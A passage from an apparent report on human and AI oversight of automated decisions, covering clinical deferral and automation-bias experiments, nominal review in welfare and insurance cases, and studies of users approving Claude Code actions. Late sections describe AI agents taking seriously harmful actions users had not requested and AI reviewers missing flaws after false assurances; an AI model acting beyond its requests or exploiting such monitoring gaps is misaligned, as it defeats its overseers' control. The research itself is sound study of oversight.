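| People decide everything and see one of three coarse probabilities | 73.2% | 72.5% |
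| AI decides the clear cases, people decide the rest without its probability | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| AI decides the clear cases, people decide the rest with its probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |

When people made every decision with the AI's help, they were no more accurate than the AI alone, which scored 73.3%. Dividing the cases between people and the AI raised accuracy to 74.9%, a small but statistically significant improvement on the AI alone.

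Once the cases were divided, showing people the AI's probability added only 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The cases left to people were those where the probability was close to even, so it gave them little information. Where the probability was more informative, following it worked better than showing it to someone. The researchers also calculated that a statistical formula combining each participant's own answer with the AI's probability could reach 75.3%, so even a much better way of advising people would have gained very little.

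Advice is worth much more where a person has to make every decision, for legal or other reasons. In that setting, it raised accuracy from 68.9% to 72.3%, and a three-level signal worked as well as the exact probability.

These participants misjudged the evidence differently from the radiologists. They gave the AI a weight of 0.8, which is nearly right, but their own opinion a weight of 1.6. When they were certain that a statement was false, it was true 29% of the time. Correcting their overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting their underuse of the AI would have raised it by only 0.1. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own ability but distrust outside advice, while amateurs do the opposite. A hospital would therefore have to measure V(x) with its own staff rather than borrow the cut-offs of 33% and 69%.

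It would also have to count misses and false alarms separately, since the fact-checking experiment treated a wrong "true" and a wrong "false" as equally bad. The method allows for this, but it handles shared evidence less well. It assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, which is generally false when the person and the AI rely on the same clues. In the fact-checking experiment, the correlation between human and AI assessments was only 0.13 to 0.20 after the researchers accounted for whether the statement was true. The correlation was higher for the mammograms with cancer that Mastrianni and colleagues studied, so predictions for a screening clinic might be less accurate.

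### What changes when the AI improves

Because V(x) describes people rather than the AI, the researchers could estimate what would happen with a better model. They ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, with web access on 5,000 of the statements.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the AI alone | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| Share of cases best left to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |
| Gain from dividing the cases, compared with the AI alone | 2.3 points | 0.4 points |

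People would still decide about one in seven cases, but most of these are near the cut-offs, where it hardly matters who decides. Asking people to decide every case with Sol's help would lower accuracy to an estimated 83.0%. Requiring a person to make each decision lowered accuracy by about one percentage point in the experiment with GPT-4o, and would lower it by more than three with Sol.

Nobody in the study worked with Sol, so the projection assumes that people would respond to its probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's. The projection also understates Sol's accuracy. The researchers examined 20 of its supposed errors and found that in 12 the database's answer was wrong or ambiguous. If those 20 are typical, Sol was wrong on only about 5% of statements. People also have few private clues when they fact-check from public sources. A family doctor who has known a patient for years would probably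 keep a larger share of the cases.

Cost is another reason to divide the work. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, 2026) argue that each further gain in an AI's accuracy costs more than the one before, so a firm often saves most by automating part of a task and paying people to do the rest. They estimate that individual firms could profitably automate only about 11% of the labour cost of tasks that computer vision could do, though the figure rises considerably when many firms share one system. Because their argument is about cost, it can favour keeping people even when they add nothing to accuracy.

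### When the AI hands a case back

A hospital that divides cases between AI and doctors needs to know how well the doctors will do on the cases they receive. Developers often use learned deferral, in which software learns from past decisions which cases to leave to a person. They usually test it by simulation, assuming that people would give the same answers after the AI defers as they gave without any AI.

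*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians from nine US states. The clinicians treated fictionalised versions of real patients who had trouble breathing. Each patient could have one or more of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, or none of them, so every case required three separate treatment decisions. An AI gave a score for each condition.

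Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. The AI showed every score to 125 of the clinicians. For the other 134, it withheld all its wrong predictions and a few correct ones (about 11% of those withheld), and showed the message "the model defers to you" instead of a score. The results below cover only decisions where the AI's prediction was marked for withholding.

| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
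|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| False negatives (needed treatment not given) | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| False positives (unneeded treatment given) | 40% | 55% | 41% |

As expected, wrong predictions led clinicians to make more false positive and false negative errors. Withholding those predictions removed the extra false positives but none of the extra false negatives. Of every 100 treatments that patients needed, clinicians failed to give 31 without AI and 42 when the AI deferred. A developer who simulated deferral using the clinicians' unaided decisions would have missed those 11 additional failures. For these patients, missing a needed treatment may do more harm than receiving an unnecessary one.

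The increase in false negatives was statistically significant, but its size is uncertain, since the confidence interval for the 42% runs from 31% to 53%. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could have contributed, though it would be odd for tiredness to increase false negatives and leave false positives unchanged. With AI, the false-negative rate was 13 percentage points higher among clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice, and 2 points higher among those who had. This suggests that experience helps, but the experienced group also included more physicians and older people, and the study was too small to separate these explanations.

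Jabbour and colleagues cite a wildlife conservation task in which deferral worked better, reducing the harm from wrong predictions. In that task, the AI showed either its whole answer or nothing. In the hospital cases, a clinician might see a high score for pneumonia next to a blank for heart failure, and the visible score may have drawn attention away from the blank.

### What a clinician can infer from silence

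Clinicians may also have read the blank as a sign that the AI had found nothing. To prevent this, the researchers required them to confirm before starting that they understood the AI might or might not have detected the condition and that they should make their own assessment. The clinicians apparently still undertreated patients, which looks like a form of omission error.

Reading an AI's silence as an all-clear could be a serious mistake. Suppose 5% of patients have a disease, and an AI defers, showing no prediction, whenever it puts the probability between 33% and 69%. Every deferred patient then has at least a 33% chance of being ill, more than six times the average. A clinician who treats the patient as though no AI had been involved would also underestimate the risk.

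In the experiment, the researchers already knew each patient's diagnosis and withheld AI predictions mainly because the predictions were wrong. A working system could not do this and would have to defer based on its own uncertainty. Clinicians could therefore learn something from a missing prediction that the participants could not, and the false-negative rates might differ.

The fact-checking experiment suggests one way to reduce ambiguity when the AI gives no assessment. When the AI decided the clear cases and withheld its probability on the rest, the researchers told participants that 57% of the remaining statements were true. Overall accuracy then came within 0.1 points of the prediction. A hospital could similarly tell clinicians what share of deferred patients turn out to have the condition. A clinician who knows that one in three does would have less reason to take a missing assessment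 as a sign that the patient is well. Jabbour and colleagues did not test this approach, and a true-or-false question is much simpler than three overlapping diagnoses.

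## Measures meant to keep the expert checking

Hospitals and software designers have tried to stop over-reliance at nearly every step in how it develops. They can ask for the expert's opinion before showing the AI's, so that the AI's answer does not anchor the expert's. They can make an answer easier to check, point out which answers most need checking, or give the expert a stronger reason to check. They can also search the records of many cases for errors that individual experts missed.

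### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Cognitive forcing began in fields such as medicine, with checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" that interrupt a doctor's snap judgement. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice. They showed 199 online participants photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI recognised that ingredient 75% of the time. In the ordinary designs, its suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately. In the forcing designs, participants saw the suggestion only after giving their own answer, waiting 30 seconds, or clicking a button.

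| | No AI | Suggestion and explanation at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance, but when the AI was wrong, participants still did far worse than people would have done without it. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% on questions where the AI was right, so participants may have become more sceptical of good suggestions too. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer having people decide first over a simple delay.

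Participants found the forcing designs more complex, however, and those who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A hospital that let its staff choose their favourite design might therefore get the least safe one.

Professionals also become more independent of an AI when they decide before seeing its answer. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Those who recorded their own answers before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their minds afterwards. They took no longer, but were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, so those who ignored it missed some correct answers. But radiologists who saw its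 answers immediately gained only slightly in accuracy, because they accepted its errors as well.

In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 US physicians to see a customised GPT-4's opinion before or after forming their own. The order made little difference to average scores, which were 85% when the AI went first and 82% when the physician did, a gap that could be chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, physicians who saw the AI's opinion first did 8.9 percentage points better (confidence interval 1.1 to 16). Deciding first took physicians about a minute longer per case, but this difference was not statistically significant.

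The trial also revealed a problem peculiar to language models. When physicians decided first and then pasted their answers into the chat, the model tended to repeat them, even though the researchers had instructed it to analyse the case independently. In a sample of 29 such cases, the model's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% in matched cases where the model had gone first. A physician could easily mistake this repetition for independent confirmation. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reports that newer models can also follow a clinician's lead, whether it is right or wrong. Designers could avoid the problem by having the AI finish its analysis before it receives the physician's answer, and hiding the result until the physician has decided.

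Deciding before seeing the AI's advice does not always make people more independent of it. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), five specialists who decided first ended up agreeing with the AI more closely than did six physicians who worked alongside it, and both groups had similar gains in accuracy. With so few people, individual habits could explain the difference. But deciding first also failed to help in the heart-sound experiment, so the evidence that it improves physicians' decisions is weak.

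### Explanations

Designers have often hoped that an AI's explanation would expose its mistakes. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) tested this with more than 1,500 online participants, who judged whether reviews of beer and books were positive and answered law school admission test questions. The AI was about as accurate as the participants. On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time, the AI 84%, and people who saw the AI's answer and confidence 89%. When the AI also highlighted the words behind its answer, people were right 88% of the time.

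The average combined two opposite effects. On beer reviews and admission questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. People seem to have treated an explanation as a reason to agree. Book reviews were an exception, possibly because most people could recognise the AI's errors there without help.

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. An explanation should therefore help only if checking it takes much less effort than solving the problem alone. They tested this with mazes that had four possible exits and an AI that chose the right one 80% of the time. The explanation was a highlighted path, which ran through a wall whenever the AI was wrong.

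The highlighted path did not measurably reduce over-reliance on small and medium mazes, but it did on the largest, where finding the exit alone was hard. Written directions such as "left, up, right" did not help, because following them took too much effort. Over-reliance almost disappeared when the researchers coloured the path blue after it crossed a wall, though only 15 people saw that version.

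Explanations from medical AI seldom prove that its advice is wrong. A highlighted area on a scan shows a radiologist where to look, but not whether the shadow there is cancer. This may be why results with clinicians are mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* reviewed 13 studies of explanations and clinical performance, of which 5 found an improvement, 6 no effect and 2 a decline. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reported an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone and 87.7% with an AI's prediction. Adding a visual explanation raised accuracy to 88.5%, which was not a significant gain over the prediction alone.

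Language models can explain their advice in sentences, and the format of the explanation matters. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 US radiologists diagnose 20 cases each, either without AI or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4.

| Advice | Change in accuracy compared with no AI | Radiologists who followed a wrong diagnosis |
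|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | +5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| List of five possible diagnoses | +2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the explanation was correct. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists judge whether to trust the model. The table offers limited support for this, because radiologists who saw hardly any explanation followed wrong diagnoses about as rarely as those who saw the reasoning. The model was also right more often when it reasoned in steps (80% against 75%). Step-by-step reasoning still performed better after a statistical adjustment for the model's correctness, but not when the analysis included only cases where all three formats were right or all were wrong. The evidence against the list is stronger. Its five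 options may look complete, so that a radiologist stops considering others.

Citations are another form of explanation, and they give some indication of whether an answer is right. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, the model was right on 93% of questions when physicians judged that a citation supported its answer, and on 66% when they judged that none did. But citations also led physicians to give up correct answers for wrong advice, which they did only 8% of the time without a supporting citation. The evidence on wrong advice comes from only 48 decisions, and the researchers did not randomly assign which answers had convincing citations.

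### Confidence scores

A confidence score can help an expert decide what to check when time is limited. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, researchers split 50 beer reviews into halves by the AI's confidence, and the less confident half contained 7 of the AI's 8 errors. Someone who carefully checked only those 25 reviews could have caught those 7 errors but would have missed the eighth, which was in the more confident half.

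This works only if the scores are calibrated. The researchers had to correct the model's scores before using them, as is often necessary with neural networks. Of the 90 participants who mentioned using the scores, about a quarter described a personal cut-off, typically between 80% and 90%, below which they distrusted the AI.

Suppose an AI produces 1,000 outputs and a doctor checks only those with a stated confidence below 90%. The other 800 go unchecked, and their average stated confidence is 95%. If the scores are calibrated, 40 of those 800 are wrong, but if the AI is right on only 85% of them, 120 are. The doctor sees the same scores either way, so a miscalibrated score can be worse than none if it persuades the doctor to skip cases that needed checking.

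Even showing experts how uncertain the AI is may not help. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar, a Harvard researcher, about an experiment with 227 radiologists. AI assistance worked best when the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident, while uncertain AI predictions made performance worse. In the meal experiment, telling participants the AI's confidence when that confidence was low worked no better than giving them an explanation alone.

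### Warnings and experience of errors

People might check more if they knew how an AI fails. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that, in three experiments, participants who classified tissue samples with help from a biased AI picked up less of its bias when they were warned. The researchers invented the samples, the diseases and the AI so that nobody had prior knowledge. Pathologists might respond more or less strongly to a warning because they have years of experience.

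Experiencing errors does not necessarily teach someone to recognise the next one. Participants in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* learned after every answer whether they had been right. One reported ignoring the AI's advice after getting two answers wrong. Another, after making several mistakes of their own, "just switched to going with Marvin's recommendation every time" (Marvin was the AI). Both had formed a general opinion of the AI, which is less useful than knowing which cases it gets wrong.

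Training that shows too many obvious errors could also cause algorithm aversion. The physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI still did worse when the chatbot's advice contained errors. Hospitals may benefit more from showing staff the kinds of patients or images on which their own system fails, if they have recorded enough errors to identify them.

### Making people answerable

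Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested accountability as a remedy in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), using a simulated flight task. Participants who expected to be held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. The benefit depended on what people were accountable for, so a hospital that holds radiologists accountable only for how many scans they read should not expect the same result.

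Workplaces often hold experts accountable for disagreeing with the AI rather than for being accurate. Hotline staff in Allegheny County needed a supervisor's approval to override some recommendations, but not to follow them. Bail judges may find a mistake easier to defend if they followed a risk score. Both groups have a reason to defer, even if deferring produces more errors. To reproduce the treatment in the experiment, an employer would have to ask experts for their reasons in a sample of all cases, including those where they agreed with the AI. This would take time for both the experts and the reviewers.

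### Planted cases

A hospital can measure whether reviewers are checking by inserting cases with known answers. Airport security services do something similar when they project images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary bags. The hospital could add old scans that the AI had wrongly cleared or flagged, and count how many the radiologist corrected. It would also need to include scans that the AI got right, since a reviewer who overturned everything would catch every planted error.

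A test with few planted errors gives only a rough estimate of the share a reviewer catches. If a reviewer catches 14 of 20, the estimated rate is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 88%. If the reviewer catches 70 of 100, the interval narrows to about 60% to 79%. Reading 100 additional scans is a lot of extra work for one radiologist, so a hospital might pool the results of a whole department.

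Planted errors can also make reviewers look better than they are, because they make errors more common and so easier to spot. Reviewers who recognise a test case may look harder at it than at a real one. The hospital must also keep planted results out of patients' records. The heart-sound experiment resembled such a test, since its AI was deliberately made to fail.

### Monitoring across many cases

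Hospitals and developers can detect patterns that are invisible to any one doctor. Take the earlier example of doctors who are right 80% of the time and an AI that is right 96% of the time. They disagree in 22.4% of cases:

0.96 × 0.20 + 0.04 × 0.80 = 0.224

If a fault lowers the AI's accuracy to 86%, disagreement rises from 22.4% to 28.4% of cases. A doctor with 20 cases a week would have about six disagreements instead of four or five, which looks like an ordinary week. In a hospital with 1,000 cases, disagreements would rise from 224 to 284. That increase of 60 is far more than the normal variation of about 13 in either direction.

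This calculation needs the doctors' first opinions. If they see the AI's answer before they decide, they may adopt many of its errors, which would remove the disagreements that could have revealed the fault. Having doctors decide first may therefore be worthwhile for the record it leaves, even if it does not improve their decisions. A rise in disagreement shows only that something has changed, and somebody still has to find out whether the cause is the software, the doctors or a new mix of patients.

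Few hospitals have a tested procedure for monitoring clinical AI after launch. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* argues that researchers now need to establish which measurements should trigger action and how to audit accuracy when the true diagnosis arrives late or never, and no longer need to show that monitoring is desirable. Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI, none of which reported a formal way for clinicians to oversee the system after launch. Some of the hospitals may have had one that the studies did not mention.

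### Which measures work outside the laboratory

Breast screening services already use versions of the approach in which experts decide before seeing the AI's answer. Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026) report in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* that radiologists in MASAI read each scan first without the AI's marks and then with them. In PRAIM and GEMINI, the AI's alerts also appeared only after a radiologist had reached a first decision. These studies show that this order is practical in a busy service, but none compared it with showing the AI's answer first, so they cannot show that it reduced over-reliance.

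The evidence for monitoring is more direct. Kelly and colleagues ran their AI in the background at two screening services, found that its threshold was unsuitable, and corrected it. In Allegheny County, by contrast, hotline staff received faulty scores for some time.

The evidence for explanations and confidence scores comes from experiments, some with practising doctors but most using prepared cases. The evidence for warnings and accountability comes mainly from simulated tasks, which are less like clinical practice. Airport security uses planted cases, but that does not show how well they would work with doctors reviewing an AI. A hospital that wants to try several of these measures could start by recording doctors' first opinions on a sample of cases, so that it can then test whether anything else it introduces changes how often they catch the AI's errors.

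## When human review is a formality

In nominal review, a person reviews every decision but changes almost nothing. An organisation that keeps no record of its reviewers' first opinions can still tell customers and regulators that a person makes every decision, and may believe it. According to *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a "token gesture" does not count as human involvement under European data protection guidelines. However, a token review can look the same as a real one on paper.

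### How advice turns into a decision

Workload alone can turn software's advice into the final decision. Suppose a caseworker has 60 files to finish in a 450-minute day. Reading a file and accepting the software's recommendation takes 7 minutes, so accepting all 60 would leave 30 minutes. Rejecting a recommendation takes another 20 minutes, because the caseworker has to look up records and write a justification. The caseworker can therefore reject only one recommendation a day. If the software is wrong in 10% of cases, at least five of the day's six errors go through, however good the caseworker's judgement is.

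The software's answer is usually already on the screen, so a caseworker who does nothing accepts it by default. Many employers, like the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, require an explanation or a supervisor's approval only when staff disagree with the software.

Performance targets add to the pressure, especially if managers judge staff by how closely their decisions match the software's output. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, the social psychologist Spatola (2026) argues that scarce time and productivity targets make it rational for individual officials to defer to the machine. The article is an opinion piece, but it draws on Spatola's own experiments, in which people who received direct answers relied on the system more over time and then missed even obvious errors.

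Many of these errors go unrecorded if the database stores only the final decision. A recommendation that someone accepted after ten minutes' thought looks the same as one they accepted without reading. Managers may then take a high rate of agreement as proof that the software is accurate, when staff agreed mainly because disagreeing took too long.

### Profiling the unemployed in Poland

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. A formula scored 24 items, eight of them from existing records and the rest from an interview with a counsellor. The software put about one in three people in the third profile, which excluded them from nearly all the regular programmes.

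Formally, the software advised counsellors, who made the decision. But *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, reports ministry figures showing that counsellors changed the profile in only 0.58% of cases. At that rate, a counsellor with the average caseload of 234 people would have changed one or two profiles. Other counts are higher, but still below 4%.

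Counsellors knew they could change a profile, since almost half of them had done so at least once. But they had to type a justification for any change, which the ministry could inspect, whereas they could accept a profile without explanation. The software also warned them that it recorded every change. In 2015, 69% of the interviews took four minutes or less, which left at most 15 seconds for each question the counsellor had to answer. Many counsellors treated the computer's profile as final, according to HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), while others treated it as one part of a broader assessment.

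Counsellors also influenced the result by choosing which preset answers to enter, and the override rate does not measure this. The list of obstacles to finding work had no entry for homelessness. One counsellor described entering "too much competition" for a homeless person whose main problem was the lack of an address. Another strategy was to make sure that homeless people ended up in the third profile whatever their score. Unemployed people could not see which answers the counsellor had ticked, and they could not appeal. Counsellors therefore used a good deal of judgement when entering answers, where nobody could check it, and hardly any when they were supposed to review the software's result.

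Nobody knows how many people received the wrong profile, because there was no reliable way to determine the right one. *Are the algorithms misleading?* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, 2021) argues that the data about the unemployed were unreliable and that the designers misapplied a psychometric model and fitted the formula to assumptions made in advance rather than to the results of their analyses. GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) reports that in an official evaluation, 44% of job-centre staff called the tool useless for their everyday work.

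The unemployed suffered the consequences of any errors. The ministry that designed the formula refused to publish it until a court ordered its release in 2016. Poland's Constitutional Court ruled in 2018 that the law behind the profiling was unconstitutional, and the government abandoned the system a year later. The court based its ruling on data protection, so it did not settle whether individual profiles had been correct.

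More attentive counsellors would have solved only part of the problem. *How Context Matters*, a study of the same system, found that policy, the organisation, professional norms and the technology all affected how well counsellors could oversee the system.

### Denied claims at US insurers

American health insurers have faced similar accusations, although courts have yet to establish many of the facts. In November 2023 the families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth over nH Predict, software that estimates how long an older patient will need care in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. They allege the company used these estimates to stop paying for care that the patients' doctors considered necessary. UnitedHealth says the tool only helps to plan care and that its physicians decide on coverage under Medicare's rules.

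If the families are right, staff targets were part of the reason. The health news outlet STAT reported in 2023 that managers told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the length the software predicted, which is less than five hours for a predicted stay of 20 days. An employee with such a target has almost no freedom to disagree with the software, even if the job officially allows it.

The families also allege that the software has an error rate of 90%, because patients who appealed against a denial won more than nine times out of ten. That inference is weak because, by the families' own account, only about 0.2% of patients appeal. Out of 100,000 denials, there would be 200 appeals and at least 180 reversals, and nobody would have re-examined the other 99,800. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true share of wrong denials could be far below 90%. But the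 low number of appeals isn't evidence of accuracy either, since a sick patient may give up.

In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the families' claims but let them pursue the claim that UnitedHealth had broken its contract. UnitedHealth's policy documents had told patients that its clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. The judge did not decide whether the software had made them instead.

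Cigna, another insurer, reportedly used a simpler system. In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described software that compared the diagnosis on a claim with the tests Cigna would cover for it, and passed mismatches to a company doctor to reject in batches. According to internal documents they obtained, doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna responded that the process covered mostly inexpensive tests and took place after treatment, and that the software was not AI.

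The reported times show that the doctors could not have read the patients' files, but not how many denials were wrong, since a simple mismatch between two codes may be a good reason to refuse payment. In both cases the patient, or a hospital left with an unpaid bill, bore the cost of a wrong denial and had to appeal to get anyone to look at it again.

Some states now require a clinician to decide whether to deny care as medically unnecessary. California has required a licensed physician or another qualified health professional to make this decision since January 2025. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 requires an insurer's medical director to review such denials individually and use independent medical judgement. The Arizona wording addresses the harder problem of ensuring that review involves more than a signature. Cigna's denials already had a doctor's signature, so a law requiring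 only that would not have changed how they were made.

### Robodebt and the citizen as reviewer

Australia's government went further and removed most of the human review. Its Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, was used to find people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. Benefits depended on a person's income in each two-week period, but the tax office held only annual figures. Officials had previously investigated discrepancies themselves, for example by asking employers for pay records. Under Robodebt, the department asked the recipient to explain the discrepancy. If the recipient did not, the department spread the annual income evenly over the year.

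This produced false debts for people with irregular work. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 every two weeks for half the year, then lost the job and correctly claimed benefits for the other half. Their annual income was A$26,000. Averaging it over 26 two-week periods gives A$1,000 in each, including the 13 in which they earned nothing, so it looks as though they hid income while claiming benefits.

The department still had the legal duty to establish that a debt existed, but in practice the recipient had to disprove it, sometimes with payslips from several years earlier. Only the recipients checked the calculation, and they had no training, no access to the department's records and often no idea how the department had arrived at the figure. The software was also extremely simple, so harm on this scale did not require an advanced model.

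A federal court found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.73 billion from some 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it. The court approved a settlement that included refunds and A$112 million in compensation, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, reported in July 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". It heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt claims. The inquiry placed responsibility on ministers and senior officials, who had continued the scheme despite warnings about its legality, but taxpayers paid the compensation, years after recipients had lost the money.

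### Childcare benefits in the Netherlands

The Dutch tax authority used a model to score applications for childcare benefits by their risk of being wrong, and staff examined those with the highest scores. Formally, the model only chose which files a person would look at. But Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the official who received a file got no information about why its score was high. Without that information, an official cannot tell whether the model has found evidence of fraud or reacted to something irrelevant, and may start by assuming that the parent did something wrong.

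In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the model's use of whether an applicant was a Dutch national as a risk indicator was unlawful and discriminatory. A parliamentary inquiry, in its report *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), also blamed officials for treating whole groups of parents as fraudsters, the law for leading them to reclaim an entire year's benefit over a small mistake, and the courts for upholding this for years. There is no reliable figure for how many of the wrongful accusations began with the model's score.

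The scandal harmed tens of thousands of parents and left many deeply in debt. The government resigned over it in January 2021 and set up a compensation scheme, and the data protection authority later fined the tax authority €2.75 million. As in Australia, the people harmed had spent years contesting individual decisions before anyone examined how the state made them.

### Approving an agent's actions

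The same problem affects a very different group of reviewers, the users of AI agents. These are systems that can act, for example by running code or sending messages. By default, Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code originally asked its user to approve each action.

As users gain experience, they more often let an AI agent act without approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching and stepping in when necessary.

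That interpretation is plausible, but interruptions are a poor measure of how many errors people catch. When Claude classified the reasons for a sample of interruptions, only 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow or doing too much. People who reach 750 sessions may also differ from those who stop using the product earlier, so the figures do not prove that experience changed anyone's behaviour. In a separate sample of actions by customer-built agents, people had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, where errors were probably harder to spot.

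Six months later, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users approved 97% of requests for permission but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented before starting work. Users evidently can say no when a proposal is worth reading and they have an opinion about it. A request to run one command, perhaps the fiftieth that day, gets less attention. About 62% of users had at some point switched the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for commands.

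To find out whether people were really checking, the company paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent in a test environment. In each session, the researchers replaced one request for permission with an obviously dangerous command. Testers blocked it 13.6% of the time. The company gave the same commands to "auto mode", in which a second AI system reviews the agent's actions, and it blocked 89%. The reported counts give this breakdown:

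| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a person and auto mode had both checked every command, and either could block it, they would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, compared with 937 for auto mode alone. If their errors had been independent, testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode allowed. They caught 6, so the commands that auto mode missed also tended to get past people.

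Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. This drop would be expected if people stop reading commands after a long run of harmless ones.

Anthropic published these results to justify a change to its product, and the experiment may exaggerate how careless people are. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a command had destroyed a file. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in the same test, which a full comparison would need. Among real sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But a model graded the harm, and users had chosen their own mode, so other differences between the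 sessions could explain part of the gap.

In August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans, which moved the user from in the loop to on the loop. Previously, the user formally authorised every command and was logged as having approved whatever went wrong. Judging from the experiment, that approval often meant very little. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

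### When an AI does the reviewing

Replacing an inattentive person with a second AI system helps only if that system does its own checking. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested whether AI reviewers defer to other software in the way people do. They asked language models to find security flaws in code and gave them notes supposedly produced by an analysis tool. Some notes were true, while others falsely stated that a safety check was present or missing. The models could have detected both kinds of error by reading the code.

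False assurances misled many of the models. Deepseek-chat found 75% of the flawed pieces of code when the notes were true, but 64% when they contained a false assurance. In a follow-up test, four of seven models did 13 to 19 percentage points worse. False warnings did not significantly reduce the accuracy of any of the 11 model versions tested. They helped deepseek-chat, which correctly cleared 79% of the sound code after a false warning and 67% after a true note. The warning seems to have prompted the model to look for the supposedly missing check, which it then found.

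Deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the false warnings in its answers but only 28% of the false assurances. When the researchers asked it to verify each statement separately, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false warnings. It could therefore detect most of the false assurances, but usually didn't check them unless asked. This resembles omission errors in people.

Telling the models to be more careful did not reliably help. Rewording the assurances as claims to be verified raised deepseek-chat's detection of flaws by 18 percentage points on the first set of code but by only 7 on new code, and the smaller gain could be chance. It worked better to check each note against the code in a separate request, after which the reviewing model was given the notes that the code contradicted. On new code with false assurances, this raised deepseek-chat's detection from 54% to 66%. For a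 second model, qwen-plus, the improvement was half as large and could be chance.

Liu and Gao invented the false notes and showed the models single functions rather than whole programs, so the effect may be larger or smaller in practice. They did not test auto mode or any model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. A company that uses one AI system to review another should still find out what its reviewer does when the first system wrongly reports that everything is in order.

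### Telling real review from nominal review

People often cite a low override rate as evidence of nominal review, but on its own it proves nothing. Compare two reviewers who each see 1,000 outputs, one from an accurate AI and the other from a poor one:

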